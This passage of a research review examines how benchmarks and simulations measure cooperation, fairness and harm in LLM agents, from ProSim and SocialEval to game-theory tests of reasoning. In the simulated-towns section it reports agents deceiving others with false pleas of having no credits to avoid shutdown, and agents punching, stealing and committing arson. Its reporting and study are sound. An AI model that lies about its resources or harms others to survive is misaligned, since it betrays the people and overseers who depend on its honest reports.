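In the closer study, the researchers estimated how much each trait in the profile affected the ratings. A tendency to help without expecting a reward mattered most for both GPT-4o and people. This is weaker evidence of human-like psychology than it seems, because the agent's trait score works as an instruction in its prompt, whereas a person's questionnaire score describes a disposition they already have. One profile printed in Zhou and colleagues' preprint, for example, mentions "a very high tendency to help others without expecting rewards".

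The researchers then added a policy to each scenario: a payment, a moral appeal, the example of other people, or a rule with penalties. Payments worked well on people but unevenly on the models. Rules with penalties raised willingness most consistently. But under the donation rule, anyone who refuses to give ¥1,000 faces punishment, so a higher rating is better evidence of obedience than of generosity.

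### Paying to punish unfairness

ProSim's second study uses third-party punishment, a method from experimental economics in which an uninvolved judge can pay to penalise someone for treating another person unfairly. In each of 60 trials, Player 1 divides $30 with Player 2. The judge can accept the division and receive $10, or pay a fee to reduce Player 1's earnings to zero. Player 2 keeps the same amount either way.

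Suppose Player 1 keeps $20, and punishment costs the judge $4.

| Judge's choice | Player 1 | Player 2 | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | $20 | $10 | $10 | $40 |
| Punish | $0 | $10 | $6 | $16 |

A judge who cares only about money never pays to punish. Punishment doesn't help Player 2 either, and it cannot teach Player 1 to behave better in later trials because both players are new each time. It also destroys $24, so it is a mistake if the goal is to maximize the group's total payoff. It makes sense only as a way to enforce a norm or to express anger or envy.

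The fair trials help to separate envy from a concern for fairness. When Player 1 splits the money evenly, both players receive $15 and the judge still gets $10. A judge who resented being poorer would have a reason to punish this split too, at least when punishment was free. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o punished unfair divisions but not fair ones, which fits a fairness norm better than envy. They punished the most unequal divisions more often than people did.

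People also punished less as the cost rose. DeepSeek punished unfair divisions often, almost regardless of cost. Llama also punished often but distinguished less between levels of unfairness, and Qwen rarely punished at all.

The prompt told the agents that a gift of exactly $15 may indicate a fair division and that other divisions are "not absolutely fair", so a model could find the threshold by reading the instructions. The agents also had to rate their emotions before choosing, which may have drawn their attention to the unfairness. The offers ranged only from $10 to $15, so the study did not test how agents respond when Player 1 keeps everything.

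### How unfair treatment spread in ProSim

The third study introduced unfair policies. Under unequal rewards, some agents volunteered but did not receive the payment they had been promised. Under unequal burdens, everyone had to donate the same amount, which was much harder for agents with low incomes. GPT-4o and DeepSeek agents answered once before learning about the unfairness and again on a simulated second day, with a record of their earlier decisions. Unequal rewards reduced their prosocial scores by 25–32%, and unequal burdens by 19–23%.

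Zhou and colleagues conclude that fair recognition matters more to the agents than fair burdens. But they tested rewards only with volunteering and burdens only with donating, so the difference could come from the activities. They also don't describe a control group that answered on both days without hearing about unfair treatment, which would show how much of the drop came from being asked again.

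A separate simulation followed 104 GPT-4o agents for 30 rounds to see whether the effect would spread. Each agent had six neighbours on average, and a random tenth of the links between agents were active in any round, so an agent averaged 0.6 contacts per round. The researchers exposed 20% of the agents to unequal burdens at the start. By round 10, most agents reported feeling unfairly treated, and the number of highly prosocial agents kept falling.

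The rules of the simulation explain part of this spread. According to Zhou and colleagues, an agent that met a member of the affected group received an account of the unfair treatment. If its prosocial score then fell and its sense of unfairness rose, it joined the affected group and passed the account on. GPT-4o determined how the agents reacted, but the paper describes no rule by which well-treated agents could spread good news, so grievances could only accumulate.

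ProSim's designers complain that earlier tests are one-shot and confined to money. ProSim does more to address the second problem than the first. It includes situations other than investment games, such as borrowing a camera and sorting rubbish, although its punishment task is still about money. That task's 60 trials are separate decisions. The network study runs for many rounds, but it and the remaining study record only stated willingness, so the network study tracks changes in intentions rather than behaviour.

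### Choosing the next line in a script

Branching scripts make an agent face the consequences of its choices, at least within a story. *SOCIALEVAL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses 153 scripts, written by screenwriters, in which the model plays the main character. At each turning point, the model picks one of about two lines of dialogue, and its choice determines the next scene. The average script has 9.5 possible plots but only 1.4 endings in which the character achieves its goal. The screenwriters marked these endings in advance, so the main score doesn't require a judge.

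The scripts range from altruism to open conflict. For the English versions, the table shows how often people and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached a successful ending.

| Type of script | People | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial (cooperation, negotiation, assistance, altruism) | 59.9% | 52.8% |
| Competition | 40.0% | 30.8% |
| Antisocial (goals that harm others) | 50.0% | 26.4% |

The gap is widest in the antisocial scripts. Chen and colleagues also found that models preferred friendly lines even when these led to failure, while people adapted their tone to the goal. The benchmark's score therefore can't serve as a measure of prosocial behaviour, because a model succeeds in these scripts by manipulating somebody skilfully and fails if it refuses, even though refusing seems to reflect well on its character. The human averages are rough, as each participant played only 14 scripts.

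Fixed options may also leave out what the model would have written on its own. To check this, Chen and colleagues asked five models to write the next line themselves. In English, 60% of these lines resembled one of the options, and in those cases the models chose the matching option about 80% of the time. The choice therefore matched the model's own line in roughly half of all English cases (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48).

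### Conversations with goals and secrets

In role play, agents don't choose from fixed options. For *AgentSense*, Mou, Liang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to turn scenes from film and television scripts into 245 templates, with the original names and plots disguised. They filled each template with five different casts, for a total of 1,225 scenarios. Each character has one or more goals, such as building a relationship or obtaining information, and some have a secret. The agents talk for about 15 turns. Afterwards the researchers ask each agent and its partners whether the agent achieved its goals, and have outside models judge the transcript.

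Mou and colleagues use the five casts to test directly how stable a model's scores are. For each template, they calculate the standard deviation of the model's scores across the casts, then average it over all templates. Suppose a model achieves its goals 80% of the time with every cast in one scene, but between 40% and 100% of the time in another. Its average might be similar in both, but only the first result is much use for predicting how it would do with a new cast. Mou and colleagues found that characters' profiles and the choice of partners both affected performance.

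As with SocialEval, a character can achieve its goal without treating others well, since the goal may be to win a competition. GPT-4o's role in the benchmark is also awkward, because it wrote the templates, was one of the three judges, and ranked first among the agents.

The Concordia contest, held at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2024, tested whether agents could find mutual gains with unfamiliar partners. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues describe it in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025). Entrants submitted agents, which were placed in text-based situations that ranged from negotiation to collective action. An agent could not rely on the generosity of its own copies, as it can in self-play. Downes, Milletich and Hirst point out in *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) that few agents did well across structurally different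 situations. A good result in one negotiation was therefore a poor guide to results in other situations. Since entrants designed whole agents, the contest tested the agents' prompts and memory systems as well as the underlying models.

### Choices where harm pays

A test of harm avoidance needs to offer the model some benefit from causing harm, because otherwise it mainly shows whether the model notices the harm. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan, Chan and colleagues introduced in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023), uses 134 text adventure games by human writers, in which the player chooses from a list of actions and earns points for achievements. A language model labelled the scenes for deception, injury, the pursuit of power and other harms, so a program can count an agent's harmful acts alongside its points. Pan and colleagues found some tension between scoring points and behaving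 ethically, and they reduced harm by adding moral instructions. The models they tested are long out of date, but later benchmarks also measure reward and harm separately.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) sets the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game in stories where the profitable choice also breaks a moral norm. No model behaved morally throughout, and a model's choices could change with the game, the story, the partner's behaviour or a threat to the model's survival. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) uses scenarios that describe serious risks from AI and have the payoff structures of well-known games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Models often failed to choose the action that was best for everyone together.

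These benchmarks present harms more concrete than a transfer of points, but they usually list the harmful act among the agent's options. An agent at work also has to notice that an ordinary-looking step, such as leaving a fact out of a summary, will hurt someone. The benchmarks may therefore miss the kind of harm that subtle requests elicited in *Capability Is Not Propensity*.

### Five simulated towns

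In 2026 the company Emergence AI tested agents in five simulated towns, without a list of dilemmas or a final question (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, *Emergence World*, 2026). Ten agents lived in each town for up to 15 days. A different model ran all the agents in each of four towns, and the fifth had a mixture of the four models. The agents had more than 120 tools for actions such as moving, writing, voting, paying, punching, stealing and burning down buildings. Every agent lost energy over time and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits, and each agent started with three.

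The table's crime counts come from Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and its survival and deception figures come from Akkil and colleagues. Crimes are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson. Deceptions are lies that the researchers confirmed from the town's records.

| Town | Crimes | Survivors | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 12 |
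| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |

The crime totals are not directly comparable because the runs differed in length. Grok's town lasted about four days and had around 46 crimes a day, the same rate as Gemini's town over 15 days. GPT-5 mini's agents committed almost no crimes, but they did little to stay alive, and all died within a week. Survival isn't a better measure of good behaviour either, since all ten agents survived in the town with the most crime.

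Fortune (2026) described Claude's town as a largely stable democratic society with no crime. The town also had the most confirmed deceptions. In nearly all of them, an agent announced that it had no credits and would shut down unless others sent some, when the town's accounts showed that it still had some. The town's rules prohibited deception as well as theft and violence, but the crime count includes only acts that use a punching, stealing or arson tool. Counting deception as a crime would have changed the ranking. Claude's agents also voted for proposals 98% of the time, which Emergence AI calls a rubber-stamp dynamic.

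### Why some agents turned to crime

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* gives survival as the motive in its headline. The detailed figures for the mixed town don't fit this well. They list 24 thefts among 237 crimes, and only theft brings in credits that an agent can spend on energy. The rest were punches and arson. (The company's announcement gives 352 crimes for the same town, and neither document explains the difference.)

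Another possible explanation is that the prompt gave agents conflicting instructions about violence. It told them that they had a need for influence, which they could meet by getting proposals accepted, writing good blog posts or asserting "social dominance through physical interactions", with punching as the first example. The next sentence said that physical violence was criminal. The conflict mediator's role description also recommended physical confrontations, and the intelligence specialist's said to "take what you can".

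The prompt's sentence about punching and dominance can't explain the differences between the towns, because all of them had the same prompts and roles. Claude's agents read that sentence and never punched anyone. But it does affect what the totals mean, because they show how models resolved a conflict between the town's law and its incentives. The totals might have been much lower without the sentence, and rerunning Gemini's town without it would be a simple check.

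Akkil and colleagues argue that crime in the mixed town depended on the model, not the role. In the same risk-taking role, violations made up 0.07% of actions with Claude in the mixed town and 3.6% with Grok in Grok's own town. But the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 114, 102 and 3 crimes, and these numbers should be closer if only the model mattered. The role descriptions do not explain the pattern either, because the agent with three crimes was the conflict mediator, whose role most openly encouraged fights.

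Emergence AI also reports that Claude's agents, which were peaceful among themselves, picked up coercive tactics from the others in the mixed town. Its evidence is three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by the agent whose job was to take risks. Grok's agents changed much more, with their violation rate falling from 4.6% in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. This agrees with the fishery experiments, where partners could change a group's results completely.

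The makers ran each town several times and say that the general pattern held, but they published figures for only one run of each and make no causal claims about the models. They also used cheaper versions of several companies' models. Such a simulation can reveal behaviour that a short test would miss, such as agents voting together peacefully while sending each other false pleas for money, but it does not measure how often a model would steal in another setting. The ten agents in a town influence one another, so even hundreds of crimes are not independent observations.

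### Kind words and kind acts

Because an LLM judge usually reads text, polite language can look like good behaviour. Suppose two agents are each asked to lend a camera. One refuses warmly, saying how much it values the friendship and that it regrets today is difficult. The other lends the camera and writes only, "Take it. Back by Friday." If the judge has to rate how caring each agent was, the refusal may score higher because it contains more of the language that usually accompanies care.

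The risk is greatest when a scenario consists only of conversation. In AgentSense, agents also describe their actions in words, so the judge has only text as evidence of both a promise and its fulfilment. Mou and colleagues chose their judges partly by comparing candidates' answers with human answers to 584 questions about whether characters had achieved their goals. This reduces errors in reading the transcript, but the people had only the same transcript, so they couldn't check whether a promise was kept either.

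The simulated towns kept a separate record of events, so researchers could check a judge's findings against the facts. Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash search the logs for deception, then compared its findings with the credit accounts and other records. Of 81 flagged cases, they confirmed 39, rejected 14 and could not verify 17. They set aside the other 11, which belonged to two experiments that Claude's agents had openly declared. In some of the rejected cases, Gemini had classed a true report of theft or arson as a fabrication, which made the agent that reported the crime look worse than one that kept quiet.

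Agents also talked about wrongdoing far more often than they carried it out. Grok's agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the records contain only two completed trades across all five towns, and no completed bribes. A judge that counted offers would have wrongly found widespread corruption. A judge could just as easily miss wrongdoing in Claude's town, where agents' false pleas for credits look like real requests for help unless the judge can also see the agents' balances.

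Researchers can reduce these errors by scoring words and outcomes separately. A log can show whether the money arrived, and a judge can then assess tone if it matters. SocialEval avoids the problem by marking its endings in advance, but this limits agents to fixed options. A judge that must assess actions should at least see a plain record of what each agent did, without the agent's own description of its motives.

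### Simulating people and testing agents

Some of these studies test whether models can stand in for people, while others test how an agent will behave when acting on someone's behalf. The same result can be good for one purpose and bad for the other. ProSim's agents are meant to resemble a human population, so a range of personalities is useful and an average willingness close to people's is a success. Someone deploying an agent has no reason to aim for the human average, and assigned personalities make it harder to see how the model would behave without them.

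Downes and colleagues argue that language models are unsuited to some simulations of people, because they learn to describe social life by predicting text but have nothing at stake in it. They think models can still simulate how things such as opinions and conventions spread from person to person, but not cooperation, punishment or bargaining, which exist only where someone could gain by acting against the group. By this standard, the spread of discontent through ProSim's network is better suited to simulation than its punishment task, where the judge has no real money to lose.

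An agent that books travel or buys goods affects people whether or not the model has interests of its own, so it is still worth testing. But the argument suggests checking whether the agent responds to the actual rules of its situation or to a familiar story about sharing.

Downes and colleagues put 540 agents in groups of four that drew on a common stock for eight rounds. In one version, each agent started with a reserve of 50 and paid 20 per round to stay in business. To survive, it had to withdraw more than 13.75 per round on average (50 + 8*w* − 160 > 0, where *w* is the average withdrawal). Between 22% and 32% of the agents, depending on the model, took too little and went bankrupt.

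The agents' restraint helped nobody, because the simulation always granted requests in full and the stock could not collapse, whatever the agents withdrew. Downes and colleagues acknowledge that this flaw prevents the pilot from testing cooperation. It also makes the absence of free riders uninformative, since there was nothing to free-ride on. The bankruptcies fit the team's view that the agents followed the story in the prompt and overlooked the rules, but poor arithmetic could also have caused them.

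## How prompt wording, stated goals and reasoning change the result

If agents follow the story in a prompt more closely than its rules, they should play the same game differently when the story changes. Researchers can test this by keeping the payoffs fixed and varying the setting, the character the agent plays, the goal in its instructions, or how much it reasons before answering.

### The same game as a business deal and a friendship

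*Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024), an early experiment on wording, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. Each model played four two-player games in five settings: a business meeting, a diplomatic summit, a negotiation over environmental rules, a talk between colleagues who want the same promotion, and a chat between friends. It played each combination of game and setting 300 times. All four games use the payoffs 10, 5, 3 and 2 but assign them to different outcomes.

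| Game | Each player if both cooperate | Lone cooperator | Lone defector | Each player if both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Snowdrift, or chicken | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Prisoner's delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The prisoner's delight is a check on the other games because cooperating is the best response whatever the partner does, so a player who defects is making a mistake or acting out of spite. GPT-3.5 often defected even in this game, and its choices depended more on the setting than on the payoffs. GPT-4 mostly cooperated in the two games where mutual cooperation has a payoff of 10 and defected in the two where a lone defector gets 10, but it cooperated in all four when the players were described as friends.

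The experiment changes the goal along with the setting, so it does not isolate the effect of wording. In the prompts, which Lorè and Heydari (2023) printed in an earlier version of the paper, the business player's goal is to seek the largest profit for the firm, and the friend's is to choose what is "most beneficial for your friendship". A model that defects against a rival firm and cooperates with a friend may be following its instructions both times.

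Another problem is that mutual cooperation doesn't maximize the total payoff in this prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 10 between them, but a cooperator and a defector earn 12, so an agent that wanted the highest total would prefer exactly one player to defect. GPT-4's cooperation between friends gave both players the same payoff, but not the highest total.

### Stories, stories with numbers and bare payoffs

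Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more recent test, *GT-HarmBench*. They used a language model to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 two-player scenarios, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas. In one dilemma, a defence minister chooses between accepting limits on autonomous weapons and racing ahead, while a rival state makes the same choice. Each of the fifteen models played against copies of itself.

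When the models read only the story, both players cooperated in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas on average. The rate was 98% for Claude Opus 4.5, 79% for GPT-4o, 59% for GPT-5.2, 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

Cobben and colleagues then added the numerical payoffs to the stories. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, this made the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less common, averaged over 14 models. It fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and became more common for Grok. When they removed the story and left only the payoffs, models defected about 91% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma.

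Some of this change may come from missing information rather than wording. The weapons story includes a risk of accidental escalation and a public that fears losing control of the technology, while the payoff table covers only the two states. A model that gives weight to outsiders therefore has a reason to accept limits in the story that it doesn't have in the table. A test of harm avoidance should measure concern for outsiders, and bare payoffs leave it out.

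Smaller changes to the prompt can also affect the result. Cook and colleagues shifted models' choices by presenting the division of a resource as a currency exchange. In Cobben and colleagues' coordination games, two copies of a model must pick the same option without communicating. They succeeded 85% of the time with the options in their original order, but shuffling the order lowered this by 10.5 percentage points on average. The copies had succeeded partly by both picking the first option listed, which has nothing to do with how they treat others.

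### Playing a character

A persona, the character that a prompt assigns to an agent, can be as short as one adjective, such as "generous" or "egoistic" in Zhang and colleagues' prompts for the dictator game.

If a model gives away more money when prompted with a generous persona, this shows that it can adopt that persona. Phelps et al. (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, describe their experiments in these terms, asking whether GPT models can act on prompts to be altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish. The answer is useful for simulating a varied population, but it gives little information about what the model does without an assigned persona.

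Personas can also have the opposite effect to the one intended. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five commercial models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas in five languages, multiplying all the payoffs by various amounts. When no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more with a selfish persona than with a cooperative one. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more with the cooperative persona. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change either player's best responses, so a change in incentives doesn't explain the reversal. Testing only one scale could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about how a selfish persona affects a model.

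Effects found in short games may also be weaker in longer tasks. Cook and colleagues found that their methods of steering models, including personas, generally worked better in one-shot allocation games than in tasks that require a series of decisions.

### What the agent is playing for

A stated goal can turn the same choice from a mistake into the right answer. Suppose an agent values its own payoff fully and gives everyone else's payoff a weight of *w*. If cooperating costs the agent *c* and brings the others a total benefit of *b*, the agent does better by its own standard if

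*wb* > *c*, or *w* > *c*/*b*

In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 point and its partner gains 2. It should therefore cooperate only if *w*, the weight it gives its partner's points relative to its own, exceeds ½. An agent told to maximise its own points should defect because its *w* is 0, while one told to maximise the group's total should cooperate because its *w* is 1.

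An agent that acts for a user is harder to classify, because its loyalty can look like selfishness. It should care about the user's payoff, but the instruction may not mention the other player. If the agent gives that player no weight, it will defect on the user's behalf. Llama 3.3 may be an example, since it made much lower offers in the ultimatum game when advising a person.

An agent with no stated goal has to supply *w* itself. Its choice is then better evidence of the model's default, although words such as "game" and "points" may also influence it. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the two main experiments on reasoning and cooperation, both leave the goal unstated.

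| Test | Goal in the prompt |
|---|---|
| *CoopEval* | The agent's own total points |
| Lorè and Heydari, business meeting | The firm's profit |
| Lorè and Heydari, friends | The friendship and the player's own values |
| Yadav and colleagues, information sharing | The whole system's revenue |
| Li and Shirado | None |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | None, but a request to find "the best strategy" |

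The last prompt is less neutral than it appears because it shows agents their accumulated payoff, and the printed example of an agent's history includes its rank in each round. An agent could reasonably conclude that it is supposed to beat the others. Li and Shirado's prompt describes the payoffs and says that everything else, including "preferable strategies", is uncertain.

### Reasoning before a single choice

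Li and Shirado first tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model that normally answers without writing out its reasoning, in a one-shot public goods game with four players. Each player starts with 100 points and either contributes them all or keeps them. The game doubles the contributions and splits them evenly, so a contributor gets back 50 points and each of the other three players gets 50. In the formula above, *c* is 50 and *b* is 150, so contributing makes sense if *w* exceeds ⅓.

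GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado made it write out five or six reasoning steps before answering, a technique called chain of thought, cooperation dropped by about 60%. With 15 steps, the model contributed in 33% of trials. In a separate condition, they asked the model to reflect on its first answer and consider the outcomes before answering again, which reduced cooperation by 57.7%.

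A model that starts at 96% can hardly become more cooperative, so almost any disturbance would lower its score, but random answers would lower it only to about 50%, well above 33%. The reflection result is weaker evidence, because asking a model to answer again may suggest that its first answer was wrong. Repeating the test with a model that had first refused to contribute would show whether reflection makes it more selfish or just more likely to switch answers.

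The model may also have supplied the goal that the prompt left out while reasoning. In one trial that Li and Shirado describe, the last of its five reasoning steps was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

The second experiment compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows the average share given in the dictator game and the percentage of 100 trials in which the model cooperated in the other two games.

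| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Every reasoning model cooperated less than its non-reasoning counterpart in all three games. Only the last pair clearly compares a single model with its reasoning switched off and on. Li and Shirado assume that the models in each family share training data and methods, but o1 may differ from GPT-4o in other ways that affect cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the last pair shows by far the smallest drops among the pairs whose non-reasoning model often cooperated. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated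 in the prisoner's dilemma, so its reasoning counterpart could hardly score lower.

Reasoning had less consistent effects on punishment. When one player took points from another, GPT-4o spent its own points to penalise the taker in 98% of trials, while the reasoning model o1 did so in 59%. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more in some games and less in others.

Li and Shirado compare their results with a well-known finding that people who decide quickly contribute more than those who decide slowly. The human evidence for this comparison is uncertain. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026) concludes that the evidence does not simply link intuition with generosity or reflection with self-interest. How decision time relates to prosocial behaviour can also depend on a person's existing preferences.

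### Ordinary and reasoning models in the same group

For their third experiment, Li and Shirado formed groups of four from GPT-4o and o1, in every possible proportion. Each group played ten rounds of the public goods game, and they ran every combination 100 times. The models received information about what had happened in the previous round but not about how many rounds would follow.

All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These figures seem to count only the points a group earned beyond what it would have had if every player had kept all their points. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so four players who always contributed would gain 4,000 points over ten rounds. If so, the GPT-4o groups contributed about 98% of the time and the o1 groups about 19%.

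In groups of two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents, GPT-4o initially contributed about 95% of the time and o1 about 20%. GPT-4o's rate then fell while o1's rose, and the group's overall rate ended below 50%. Within mixed groups, the reasoning models earned more than their partners, but groups with more reasoning models earned less overall. Both models responded to their partners, so their initial contribution rates were not fixed traits.

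### A choice between groups with and without sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether agents would also pay to enforce cooperation. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model chose individually between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Each copy then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's pool, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally.

Agents in the group with sanctions also had 20 tokens to keep or spend on rewarding or punishing one another. A token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, so it only transfers wealth. A token spent on punishment takes 3 from the recipient, which destroys 4 in total. If nobody punishes, each agent earns 20 × 1.6 + 20 = 52 per round when everyone contributes fully and 40 when nobody contributes.

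The researchers ran the simulations between January and March 2025. The table counts a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding.

| Model | Type | Average contribution | Free-riding | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
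| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Each of the four ordinary models contributed more than every reasoning model, which is the basis for the paper's title. But o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, in the study's only comparison that varies reasoning within one model. This evidence is weak because the high-effort version had only one run and its agents varied widely, but it does not support the idea that more reasoning always means less cooperation.

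Contributions also fail to show how well a group did. If *C* is the average contribution and *P* the average number of punishment tokens that each agent assigns, the average payoff is

20 − *C* + 1.6*C* + 20 − 4*P* = 40 + 0.6*C* − 4*P*

GPT-4o assigned no punishments, and the formula gives it a payoff of 48.2, close to the reported 48.1. For o3-mini at high effort, contributions alone would give a payoff of 47.5. The actual payoff was 37.0, which implies that each agent assigned between two and three punishment tokens per round. These agents contributed more than twice as much as the o1-mini agents but earned less because they punished one another heavily.

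Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also rewrote the game as a community project, with an "Independent" and an "Accountable" group. Llama's contributions barely changed, but o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% to 46%. The researchers conclude that wording did not significantly alter the models' core behaviour. A single run with the new wording cannot establish this, and a fall this large needs a proper test. The new prompt also changed the goal, because it asked agents to consider the best approach for themselves "and potentially for the community's overall success".

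### Why later results differ

Two findings from 2026 do not fit the claim that reasoning makes models selfish. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect in one-shot dilemmas whether or not they reason first. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) found no clear average difference between thinking variants and ordinary models across 41 open models and six games.

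The stated goal could explain much of the first result. *CoopEval* tells models to maximise their own points, so they cooperate little even without reasoning, and reasoning can't reduce cooperation much further. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of Li and Shirado's public goods games, which gave no goal, and in about 20% of *CoopEval*'s. The two games also differ in group size and in how much the pool grows, so the goal may not account for the whole difference.

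The choice of games also affects the result. One of the six games in the 41-model study rewards everyone most when all players make a high effort. Reasoning could help in that game but do harm in a public goods game, and averaging the results would partly cancel out the two effects. DeepSeek-V3 also behaved very differently in two games, contributing in only 23% of Li and Shirado's one-shot trials but never free-riding in the 15-round game with sanctions.

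Model generation is a third possible explanation. Most of Li and Shirado's ordinary models came out before reasoning models were common. If developers now train a model's quick answers together with its reasoning, or on the output of reasoning models, behavior from one could carry over to the other. None of these studies tested this. Model generation also can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.5 is newer than all of Li and Shirado's models and cooperated in 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas that Cobben and colleagues presented to it as stories.

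The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than whether it reasons at all. Cobben and colleagues classified the reasons four models wrote for their choices and found that the aim of maximising the player's own payoff appeared 27 percentage points more often before bad joint outcomes than before good ones. These reasons may not have caused the choices, so experiments that change the content of the reasoning provide better evidence. In one such experiment, Akata and colleagues improved GPT-4's coordination with a "social chain-of-thought" prompt, which has the model predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

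Having a model think about others also helps it compete. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a game where an employee gains by guessing when the employer will inspect. The technique raised GPT-4.1's average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8. It seems to help a model pursue whatever goal it has, prosocial or not.

An experiment to separate these explanations would use older and newer models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They would all play the same one-shot public goods game, with three different goals. The table shows how reasoning should affect cooperation under two competing hypotheses.

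| Goal in the prompt | If reasoning makes models selfish | If reasoning helps them pursue their goal |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | Falls | Falls |
| Group's total | Falls | Rises or stays high |
| None | Falls | Depends on the goal the model assumes |

The second row is decisive because the hypotheses predict opposite results there. If the prompt tells models to maximise the group's total in a game like Li and Shirado's, contributing is the correct answer. A drop in contributions with reasoning would therefore mean that reasoning pulls models towards self-interest even against their instructions. If contributions dropped only when the prompt stated no goal, the cause would be the goal that models assume for themselves. Comparing older and newer models without reasoning would show whether the starting level of cooperation has changed. The researchers would also need a control in which the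 model writes unrelated text of the same length, in case writing a long answer is enough to change its choice.

### Wordings, goals and spread

Repeating one prompt many times gives a precise measure of how models respond to that prompt, but not of how they would respond to a different version of it. When Cobben and colleagues ran 13 models five times on the same 278 scenarios, the overall score varied by 1.6 percentage points (one standard deviation). Adding numbers to the stories changed some models' scores by at least ten times as much.

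The arithmetic favours more wordings over more repetitions. Suppose a researcher tests *k* wordings, chosen at random from all the reasonable ones, with *n* trials each. If cooperation rates differ between wordings with a standard deviation of *s*, and *v* is the variance of a single trial within a wording, the standard error of the average is

√(*s*²/*k* + *v*/(*kn*))

Running more trials of the same wordings reduces only the error from random variation between trials. Suppose the cooperation rate averages 50% across wordings, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Then 100 trials of one wording leave a standard error of about 30 points, while the same total number of trials split evenly among ten wordings reduces it to about 10 points.

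Researchers should report the spread across wordings with the average, because the average helps predict the result for a new wording only if the rate is stable. The same applies to the different casts in *AgentSense*. Researchers should therefore publish the rate for each wording, along with the exact prompts and the stated goal. If they gave no goal, they should say so and list any hints, such as a score or a rank. To attribute a difference to wording, they have to keep the goal the same in every version.

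*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) gives a practical example of how to check whether prompt wording changes the result. It presents the same prisoner's dilemma in standard, moral and risk-focused wordings. It also gives the agent the history of earlier rounds as either a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics.

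## Whether cooperation responds to the stakes or repeats a default

Researchers can reword a prompt to test whether cooperation survives a change that should not affect it. They can also change the stakes, such as how likely a disaster is. An agent that weighs consequences should give up money to prevent a likely disaster, but not to prevent one that cannot happen.

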